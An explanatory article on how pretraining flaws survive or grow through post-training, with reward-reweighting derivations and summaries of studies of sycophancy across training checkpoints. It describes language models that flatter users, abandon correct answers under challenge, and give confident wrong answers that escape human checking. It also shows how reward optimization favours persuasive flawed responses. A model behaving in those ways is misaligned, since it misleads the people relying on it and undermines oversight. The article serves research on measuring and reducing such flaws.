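# How errors in a pretrained model propagate through and get amplified by alignment fine-tuning

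## Pretraining, post-training and four possible fates of a flaw

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of it from the web. In post-training, which includes what is often called alignment fine-tuning, developers train the same model further so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Pretraining leaves the model with flaws, such as repeating common false beliefs, linking occupations to genders and sometimes producing harmful text. Post-training can remove such a flaw, leave it unchanged or make it worse, and it can also add new flaws. It is hard to tell which of these happened because both phases adjust the same weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), and the weights contain no record of which phase produced what.

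### How a base model becomes an assistant

In pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. The result is a base model. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage are public (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering (midtraining), and finally on long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter version, and post-training took about nine days.

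A base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

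Several methods produce that change, and most developers use more than one.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example conversations. It scores the model only on the response tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People see two responses to one prompt and pick the better. A reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to score the chosen response $y_c$ above the rejected one $y_r$. The standard assumption ties scores to choices by

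$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c - r_r)}},$$

so a one-point lead in score means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. Since the reward model only approximates human judgement, developers usually charge the language model for drifting. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the total reward

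$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model at the start of reinforcement learning (often an SFT model and not the raw base), and λ, the KL penalty, sets the price of drift.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same kind of preference pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its unit tests. Best-of-N draws N responses from a model and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing any weights.

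### Distributions, distance and calibration

For any prompt $x$, a model defines a probability for every possible response $y$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses the difference between this learned distribution and the samples people see. If 2% of a model's responses show a flaw, ten samples will miss it about 82% of the time. Or suppose a wrong one-word answer has a probability of 40% and the right one 60%. A system that always outputs the most likely word will never show the error, but if the wrong answer's probability rises slightly above 50%, the same system will show it every time. The flaw rate used here is therefore the probability that a response shows a given flaw, averaged over a stated set of prompts.

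Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the $D_{\text{KL}}$ in the reward formula, measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. It is zero only when the two distributions match, but a small value does not guarantee that a rare flaw stayed rare. Suppose a flaw goes from 2% to 10% of responses while the relative odds among flawed responses, and among sound ones, stay the same. The divergence is $0.10\ln(0.10/0.02) + 0.90\ln(0.90/0.98) \approx 0.08$. Bai and colleagues typically saw divergences of up to 100 in their runs and set λ at 0.001, so a fivefold rise of this kind would have incurred almost no penalty.

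Calibration concerns whether confidence matches accuracy. Take a model that answers 60 questions at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, then answers 40 questions at 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The second group is calibrated. In the first, accuracy is 75%, so the model is overconfident by 15 points. Expected calibration error averages such gaps, weighting each group $B_m$ by its share of the $N$ answers:

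$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

which here comes to 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Researchers usually read confidence off the token probabilities, though some ask the model to state a percentage, and the two need not agree.

### Corrected, preserved, amplified or new

We measure the flaw on a fixed set of prompts, using either its rate or its severity throughout. The measured value is $m_0$ for the base model and $m_1$ after post-training. The floor is the value the test returns when the flaw is absent.

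| Outcome | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | $m_0$ above the floor | $m_1$ lower than $m_0$ |
| Preserved | $m_0$ above the floor | $m_1$ equal to $m_0$ within noise |
| Amplified | $m_0$ above the floor | $m_1$ higher than $m_0$ |
| Newly introduced | $m_0$ at the floor | $m_1$ above the floor |

Lambert reports that scores on most post-training evaluations in the Olmo 3 project varied with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the set-up was unchanged, so a one-point difference from a single run may be noise.

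Of the four fates, amplification and new introduction are the hardest to tell apart. If a pretrained model gives no flawed responses in 1,000 samples, its true rate could still be about 0.3%. If the post-trained model then shows the flaw 3% of the time, the flaw could be new or could have grown tenfold. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives a harmless example from word counts in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. On introspective prompts, "experience" appeared in 15% of base responses and 35% of post-trained ones, which is amplification. "Philosophy" rose from below a 9% noise floor to 34%, and it is impossible to tell from those figures whether post-training amplified it or introduced it.

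Post-training can affect different forms of sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, in different ways. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a wrong claim beside the question, every base model moved towards that claim, and moved further when it came from a professor than from a stranger with a record of being wrong. Post-training kept that ordering and in several lineages widened the gap. The study also tested whether models dropped a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". On the answers that models held most firmly, the base models almost never gave way, while the released models did so 6% to 52% of the time. Yao and colleagues call this second behaviour a product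 of post-training, which fits the results for firmly held answers. On loosely held answers, however, some base models gave way up to a fifth of the time or more, so it would be just as defensible to say that post-training amplified the behaviour.

A new flaw can also change between stages of post-training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced unwanted habits in Tülu 3 models to their SFT data. The later DPO and RLVR stages generally did not remove these habits, but strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict.

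Whether post-training appears to reduce or amplify a flaw can depend on which prompts are counted. For example, suppose a base model is tested on 10,000 prompts, 500 of them medical, and shows a flaw on 2% of both the medical and non-medical prompts. That is 10 medical prompts and 190 non-medical ones. If the flaw appears on 40 medical prompts and 60 non-medical ones after post-training, the overall rate has halved to 1%, but the rate on medical prompts has quadrupled to 8%.

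Errors can also become more severe without becoming more frequent. Suppose a model gets the same 30 questions in 100 wrong before and after post-training, but its average confidence in those wrong answers rises from 40% to 96%. Judged by error rate, the flaw is "preserved", but anyone who relies on low confidence to decide which answers a human should check can no longer catch these errors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *The Alignment Paradox*, which compared five base models with their post-trained versions.

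A third trap is counting changed answers. A model switches only when the push from the user's claim exceeds its own answer's lead, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities). For example, the base model's answer might lead by 1 and the claim push by 1.5, while after post-training the lead is 4 and the push is 2.5. Only the base model switches, so the flaw looks cured if one counts only flips, even though the claim has more influence after post-training. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, so any study that reports only flip rates is partly measuring how strongly the model favors its own answer.

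### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should at least get the same questions, with the same wording and the same order of answer options. The chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, is harder to match. A released model is trained with these markers, but a base model may not have been. Lambert notes that formatting alone can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. One remedy is to run every checkpoint with and without the template, which *As a Language Model* (2026) defends as a way to separate the effects of the weights from those of the deployment format. Yao and colleagues did this and found that the template neither created nor removed the behaviours they studied. But the method does not always work, since the Qwen3-1.7B base model produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts.

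Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence across 22,267 questions. For LLaMA-3-8B, the base model gave 18, and the post-trained model gave 637 with its template and 108 without it. Removing the template eliminated 529 of the 619 extra errors, so their conclusion that changed weights account for most of the effect is too strong for this model. For Mistral-7B the counts were 63, 1,630 and 864, so about half of the increase remained without the template. It may not be possible to fully separate the two effects anyway, because the template acts through weights that post-training fitted to it.

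Comparing checkpoints from each stage helps narrow down when a change happened. On OLMo-2-7B, failures on a recall test fell from 194 per 400 in the base model to 58 after SFT, then barely changed through DPO and RLVR. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports these figures and notes that such contrasts are observational. Each stage uses new data and a new objective and starts from the previous stage's model, so the sequence cannot show what DPO would have done if applied directly to the base model.

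The origin of a flaw can still be unclear. A bias that first becomes visible after SFT may have been in the base model all along, but without a format in which it could show. To separate the two sources, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination. Pretraining is the likelier source if a pattern of biases stays with the pretrained model across datasets, and post-training is likelier if the pattern stays with the dataset across models.

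Their two base models differed in many ways, though. A cleaner test is to pretrain several copies of one model on data that differ in a single respect and then post-train them identically, but Itzhak and colleagues decided this was too expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did it with four 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only the pretraining text about AI systems. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) uses a cheaper version, which starts from a public OLMo 2 checkpoint, alters the midtraining, and gives the treated model and its control the same post-training settings.

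### Two simple views

People often picture post-training as a thin filter over an unchanged core. A related view in the research literature, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment merely teaches it which format to use. Its proponents supported it by showing that 1,000 good examples can turn a base model into a capable instruction follower. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea measurable using the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

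The thin-filter view predicts that flaws survive fine-tuning intact and reappear whenever a prompt gets past the filter. But a small amount of information can change behaviour a lot. A few kilobytes could plausibly move a flaw rate from 2% to 60%, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect otherwise, because it concerns capabilities. Lin adds that fine-tuning rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and that the core was never neutral, because pretraining data have their own norms and omissions.

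On the opposite view, post-training overwrites whatever pretraining left. Few people defend this outright, but Tice and colleagues argue that a version of it underlies the field's focus on post-training, which assumes that pretraining produces fairly neutral material for later stages to shape. This view predicts that if differently pretrained models receive identical post-training, their flaw rates will converge.

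Amplification is awkward for both. An unchanged core should leave flaws as they were, and a full overwrite should leave nothing to amplify.

Early evidence already fit neither picture well. In 2022 Bai and colleagues tried to measure gender bias by having models complete sentences such as "The CEO was a". Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary language models to use a gendered word, so the test returned mostly noise. After they reworded the test so that both kinds of model would complete it naturally, the biases after RLHF correlated very strongly with those of the underlying model. In the large models, they resembled the biases of a plain language model sampled at a lower temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. This is compatible with preservation, and perhaps with some amplification of the strongest associations.

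## When optimizing a reward makes a flaw more common

Training a model against a reward with a KL penalty has a known best solution, which multiplies each response's probability in the starting model by a factor that grows with the response's reward. If flawed responses tend to get larger factors than sound ones, the flaw becomes more common. The new flaw rate therefore depends on both the old rate and the reward.

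The starting model, $\pi_0$, is often an SFT model, so SFT may already have changed a flaw that pretraining left behind.

### The reweighting formula

For a prompt $x$, the training objective is to find the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\right],$$

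where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, take logarithms, which gives $r = \lambda\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \lambda\log Z$. Putting this expression for $r$ into the objective leaves

$$\lambda\log Z - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

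Only differences in reward matter, because a constant added to every response's reward cancels when dividing by $Z$. If one response scores one point more than another, optimization multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and 148 at λ = 0.2. DPO aims at the same optimum by a different method, and usually writes β instead of λ.

### When the flaw rate rises

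Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to work out when a flaw grows. (They write β for 1/λ, so their β is large where λ is small.) Let $g(x,y)$ equal 1 for a flawed response and 0 for a sound one. Under the optimum, the average of $g$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,e^{r/\lambda}]/Z$. Subtracting its average under the starting model gives their covariance theorem:

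$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{r/\lambda}\right)}{Z}.$$

The theorem also holds for graded scores, such as how strongly a response endorses a claim, as long as they are bounded. For a yes-or-no flaw it becomes simpler. Write $p$ for the flaw rate in the starting model, $p^*$ for the rate at the optimum, $M_1$ for the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over the starting model's flawed responses and $M_0$ for the same average over its sound ones. Then

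$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{M_1}{M_0}, \qquad p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)(M_1 - M_0)}{Z}.$$

Optimization multiplies the odds of the flaw by $M_1/M_0$, and the flaw grows exactly when that ratio exceeds one.

In a hypothetical case, 2% of responses start out with a flaw, and every flawed response scores either one point higher or one point lower than every sound one.

| Flawed responses score | Rate at λ = 0.5 | Rate at λ = 0.2 |
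|---|---|---|
| 1 point more | 13% | 75% |
| 1 point less | 0.28% | 0.014% |

In the bottom row the rate keeps shrinking as λ falls but never reaches zero, which matters most for rare harmful behaviour.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero when the starting model never or always produces the flaw, so optimization leaves the flaw's frequency unchanged in both cases. Reweighting only moves probability among responses that the starting model already produces, so exact reward optimization can amplify a flaw but cannot create one. In practice, however, a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability. With λ = 0.1 and a one-point lead, a flaw that appears once in a million responses ends up in about 2% of them, and it would look new in any ordinary before-and-after test.

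Shapira and colleagues note that when the starting model is confident regardless of what the user believes, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and amplification effectively disappears. This holds only if $M_1/M_0$ is modest. At λ = 0.2 and a one-point lead, a rate of 0.1% still grows to 13%.

When λ is large, the size of the change is approximately

$$p^* - p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda}\left(\bar r_{\text{flawed}} - \bar r_{\text{sound}}\right),$$

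so under weak optimization the direction depends only on which group has the higher average reward. Under strong optimization, the averages can be misleading.

### How stronger optimization can reverse the direction

Suppose that flawed responses again start at 2% of the total. Sound responses always receive a reward of 1, while flawed ones receive 0 in 99% of cases and 5 in the remaining 1%. For example, most flawed responses might be clumsy, while a few are so charming that the reward model scores them far above everything else. The average reward for flawed responses is 0.05, far below the 1 for sound responses.

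At λ = 1, $M_1 = 0.99 + 0.01e^{5} \approx 2.47$ and $M_0 = e \approx 2.72$, so the rate falls to about 1.8%. At λ = 2/3, $M_1$ is about 19.1 and $M_0$ is about 4.5, so the rate rises to about 8%. As λ decreases, the rate falls to a minimum of 1.3% near λ = 1.56, returns to 2% at about λ = 0.96, and reaches 38% at λ = 0.5.

A lemma in the appendix to Shapira and colleagues' paper explains why the flaw rate falls and then rises. The derivative of the flaw rate with respect to 1/λ equals the covariance between flaw and reward under the current, partly optimized model. Early on, nearly all flawed responses score 0 and the covariance is negative. But optimization also increases the share of flawed responses that score highly, and by λ = 1.56 these initially rare responses have raised the flawed group's average reward to 1, the same as that of the sound responses. Beyond that point, further optimization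 makes the flaw more common. At λ = 2/3, high scorers make up 95% of flawed responses, compared with 1% at the start, so the typical flawed response is also of a different kind.

A pilot run with a large penalty λ could thus show a flaw becoming less common, even though the same reward makes it more common when λ is smaller. The reverse can also happen. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which agreeing with the user always earns 1, while correcting the user usually earns 0 but occasionally earns much more. Agreement then increases under weak optimization but disappears under strong optimization.

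### The same effect in best-of-N

Best-of-N reweights responses in a similar way. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's responses whose reward is no higher than that of $y$. If there are no ties, the probability that $y$ is the response returned is $\pi_0(y)\cdot N\,U(y)^{N-1}$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = N\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right).$$

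This describes the procedure exactly, whereas the formula for reinforcement learning describes an optimum that training may not reach. Best-of-N also depends only on how the reward ranks responses. If flawed responses always outrank sound ones, a flaw in 2% of samples appears in $1 - 0.98^{16}$, or 28%, of best-of-16 answers, however large or small the difference in reward. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times more likely.

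The reversal happens here as well. With the two-valued rewards above, choosing the better of two samples cuts the flaw's rate from 2% to 0.08%. But one response in 5,000 is both flawed and high-scoring, and about 2% of sets of 100 samples contain such a response, so choosing the best of 100 brings the rate back to about 2%. Choosing the best of 1,000 raises it to 18%.

### Does the reward gap predict sycophancy?

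Shapira and colleagues applied the theory to sycophancy, which a reward can favour if human raters prefer agreement. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set that draws on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and the algebra questions of AQuA. To pressure the model, the user either suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or disputes the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

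The reward gap was measured using 128 responses to each prompt, half generated under a system instruction to support the user's stance and half under an instruction to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons scored the responses: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion), and Beaver-7B (7 billion). Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user disputed an answer. It was similar across question sets and reward models, so the larger reward models were no better in this respect.

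They then used best-of-N on a different model, an SFT version of Llama 3, to test whether optimizing the reward raised or lowered sycophancy. As N grew, the sycophancy rate rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. A public checkpoint trained from the same SFT model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, was also more sycophantic than the SFT model.

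The theorem is true for best-of-N, so the best-of-N result is less of a test of it than it may appear. The experiment does show that a gap measured on one model's instructed responses carries over to another model's spontaneous ones, which was not guaranteed. The instructions also create a problem, because a model told to support the user will tend to write in a warmer, more assertive tone, which reward models may score higher. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. The prompts are also a little noisy. One that they print asks for the model's favourite colour, where agreeing with "Blue" is not really an error.

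The PPO comparison supports the theory only weakly. If the reward favors agreement on 30–40% of prompts, it favors correction on most of them, and whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the size of the reward gaps and on how undecided the starting model is on each prompt. Because the team used a ready-made checkpoint, they could not compare its change in sycophancy with a prediction from the reward used to train it.

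### The agreement penalty

If the formula is right, it also tells developers how much to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the distribution closest in KL divergence to the usual optimum that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does. There is exactly one, and developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty $c$ from the reward of every agreeing response on prompts where the user is wrong:

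$$c(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \lambda \ln\frac{M_1}{M_0}\right\}.$$

The penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{-c/\lambda} = M_0/M_1$, which cancels the amplification. When agreeing responses always lead by one point, $c$ is 1 at every λ. With the two-valued rewards, $c$ is zero at λ = 1, about 0.97 at λ = 2/3 and about 1.7 at λ = 0.5, so developers who lower λ need to recalculate it.

Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalize to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all false-belief prompts, which keeps the average rate of sycophancy at its starting level but lets the rate on individual prompts rise or fall. They tested neither version, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

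The penalty is guaranteed only to hold the flaw at its starting rate, not to correct it. Because the penalty is the same for every agreeing response, it also doesn't undo the shift in probability among those responses. In the two-valued example at λ = 2/3, the penalty returns the rate to 2%, but 95% of the remaining flawed responses are still the charming kind, which users may find harder to recognize as wrong. The method also needs a detector for agreement and a way to tell when the user is mistaken. Optimization will push the model toward any form of agreement the detector misses, such as agreement by selective framing.

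### Predicting the change from the starting model's samples

All the quantities in the covariance theorem come from the starting model and the reward, which means that developers can estimate the outcome before they train anything. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked this out for the reward itself. They began with an exact expression for the reward gained at the optimum. Take the identity $r = \lambda\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \lambda\log Z$ and average it under $\pi^*$, then under $\pi_0$:

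$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] = \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_0) + \lambda\log Z, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = -\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi^*) + \lambda\log Z.$$

The difference is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] = \lambda\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_0) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\right].$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the example where a flaw that earns one extra point grows from 2% to 75% of responses at λ = 0.2, the two divergences are about 2.39 and 1.27. Their sum times 0.2 is 0.73, which matches the gain in average reward, since 73 more responses in 100 now earn the extra point. Earlier work described the gain as growing with the square root of the KL divergence, but that is only an upper bound.

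The Jeffreys divergence involves the optimized model, which nobody has before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid the problem by rewriting the gain as a covariance under the starting model, in the same form as the theorem above. Their version allows the measured quantity to differ from the reward that training optimizes. They estimated only rewards, but putting a flaw indicator in that place gives a forecast of the flaw rate. Draw $n$ responses to a prompt from the starting model, record the reward $r_i$ and whether each is flawed ($g_i$), and compute

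$$\hat p^* = \frac{\sum_i g_i\, e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\lambda}}.$$

A developer can use the same samples to estimate the KL divergence, and so trace how the flaw rate would change as the model drifts further from its starting point.

In the experiments, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate the reward gain. The estimate converged more slowly at small λ, where a few high-reward responses receive most of the weight, and small samples systematically underestimated the gain.

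This weakness could be serious for flaws. In the two-valued example, only one response in 5,000 is both flawed and high-scoring, so a sample of 1,000 has about an 82% chance of containing none. The estimator would then predict that the flaw rate falls from 2% to about 0.45% at λ = 2/3, when it actually rises to 8%. Searching for flawed responses with high rewards would be a sensible supplement to random sampling.

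### How far training stops from the optimum

The formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close training gets on two tasks. For safety, they trained Zephyr-7B on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and for summarization, they trained Pythia-1B on Reddit posts. They used both PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. They tried at least 13 settings for each algorithm on each task. The table gives the largest reward gain within the same range of KL divergence.

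| Method | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

GRPO achieved about three quarters of the possible gain on both tasks. PPO achieved 75% on safety and 55% on summarization, though the summarization figure comes from a run the team considered too noisy for its main comparison. Best-of-N came within 2% of the limit but needed up to 10,000 samples per prompt to cover the range.

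A run that earns less reward than the limit at a given divergence has moved in directions that were not needed to increase the reward. These movements could raise or lower a flaw rate, and the formula cannot predict them. The shortfall therefore does not mean that the run produced a milder version of the predicted shift.

Developers also can't use the formula with the λ from their training configuration. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001, where a reward lead of just 0.01 for flawed responses would multiply their odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real runs stop long before the odds change that much. The formula is more useful for predicting the direction of a change, and its size at a measured KL divergence, than for predicting the rate of flawed responses at a nominal λ. It also takes the reward as given, and an error in the reward has more effect as λ shrinks.

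### Flaws that spread between prompts

The formula also assumes that training can change the response distribution for one prompt without affecting the others. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change its responses to others. If the preference data contain no conversations in which a user disputes an answer, the formula predicts no change in how the model handles such disputes.

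Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo-3-7B abandoned correct answers under challenge much more often after DPO. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged the answer in 11 different ways. The SFT model gave in 12% of the time. The rate rose to 32% after DPO and stayed near that level through RLVR. Yet only 4% of the DPO data consisted of conversations with more than one turn. A search found 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, and the model did not abandon a correct answer in any of them.

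The cause was the choice of models that wrote the data. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the trained model's sycophancy rate rose to 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses were the chosen ones, it fell to 0.6%. They also trained 15 models on data from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates.

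The logarithm comes from the reweighting formula. Under DPO, the reward implied by a trained model is $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the first model's probability for a response to the second's. A student that learns this reward from ordinary prompts and carries it over to disputes will give in more often if the model that wrote the chosen responses gives in more often than the other. So the formula may still describe the result, provided that "reward" refers to what the student has generalized from its training rather than what is scored directly in the data.

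The match is only rough, though. The original labels multiplied the odds of giving in by about four, while the swapped labels divided them by more than twenty. If swapping the labels had simply reversed the sign of a constant reward lead, the odds would have moved by the same factor in both directions.

Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked to sycophancy, but this did little to reduce it. Six other objectives that contrast chosen and rejected responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised it less than half as much as DPO, which suggests that the model was learning mainly from the difference between the two teachers.

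### Sycophancy before and after preference training

These results do not show that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in released models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models. It tested whether the models gave up a correct answer under increasingly forceful rebuttals, sided with the user's stated opinions (where 50% would be neutral), and flattered or shielded users who asked for personal advice.

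| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
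| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. By the end of SFT, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Between the base model and the end of SFT, all three models came to give in to rebuttals less often, while the other two kinds of sycophancy rose, in most cases by far more than they did in preference training. Some of these changes happened before SFT. In SmolLM3, the rate of giving in to rebuttals had dropped to 24.5% by the end of midtraining, and SFT then raised it to 53.4%. Most of that model's rise on opinions also came in midtraining. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points on opinions, came in the RLVR stage of OLMo 3. Rewards for passing automatic checks would not obviously favour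 agreement about politics or philosophy, so this may be another case of behaviour spreading between prompts.

These results are compatible with the covariance theorem, which allows a change in either direction, but they count against the common claim that preference training usually raises sycophancy. Yang and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Blank and colleagues all found that DPO made Tülu 3 somewhat less likely to give up a correct answer. But when Blank and colleagues repeated Tülu's DPO stage with responses from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. The behavior rewarded by the preference data seems to matter more than whether a developer uses preference training at all.

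The studies are harder to reconcile for OLMo 3. The same DPO stage raised the rate of giving in to rebuttals by 20 points in one study but by only 3.3 points in Yang and colleagues' study. Their rebuttals escalated to justifications and citations, and the SFT model already gave in to 60% of them, which left less room for a rise. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the odds of giving in grew about 3.5-fold in the other study and only 1.15-fold in theirs. The question types also differed, since one study used free-form mathematics and medicine questions and the other used multiple choice.

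The strength of the user's challenge probably explains another apparent conflict. Yang and colleagues report that base models gave in 59% to 78% of the time, whereas the base models Yao and colleagues studied rarely abandoned a firmly held answer when the user asked only "Are you sure?". When the user named a different answer instead, Llama 3.1's base model switched to it about half the time, regardless of how firmly it had held its own.

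Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to the training data. They extracted a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly training examples activated it. SFT and preference examples scored similarly on average, but there were 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, so they concluded that SFT provides most of the exposure. This is a fair way to assess SFT, which trains the model to imitate its examples. But preference training depends on the difference between chosen and rejected responses, and in their measurements the chosen responses scored higher in all three model families.

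Much of the sycophancy appears before post-training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints. They gave each model a short moral account, supplied its first verdict, and measured how much more often it reversed that verdict after a contrary opinion than after a neutral remark. In OLMo-3 7B, the difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when data containing instructions first entered the mix. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until SFT. Between base model and release, the difference typically changed by 0.11, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

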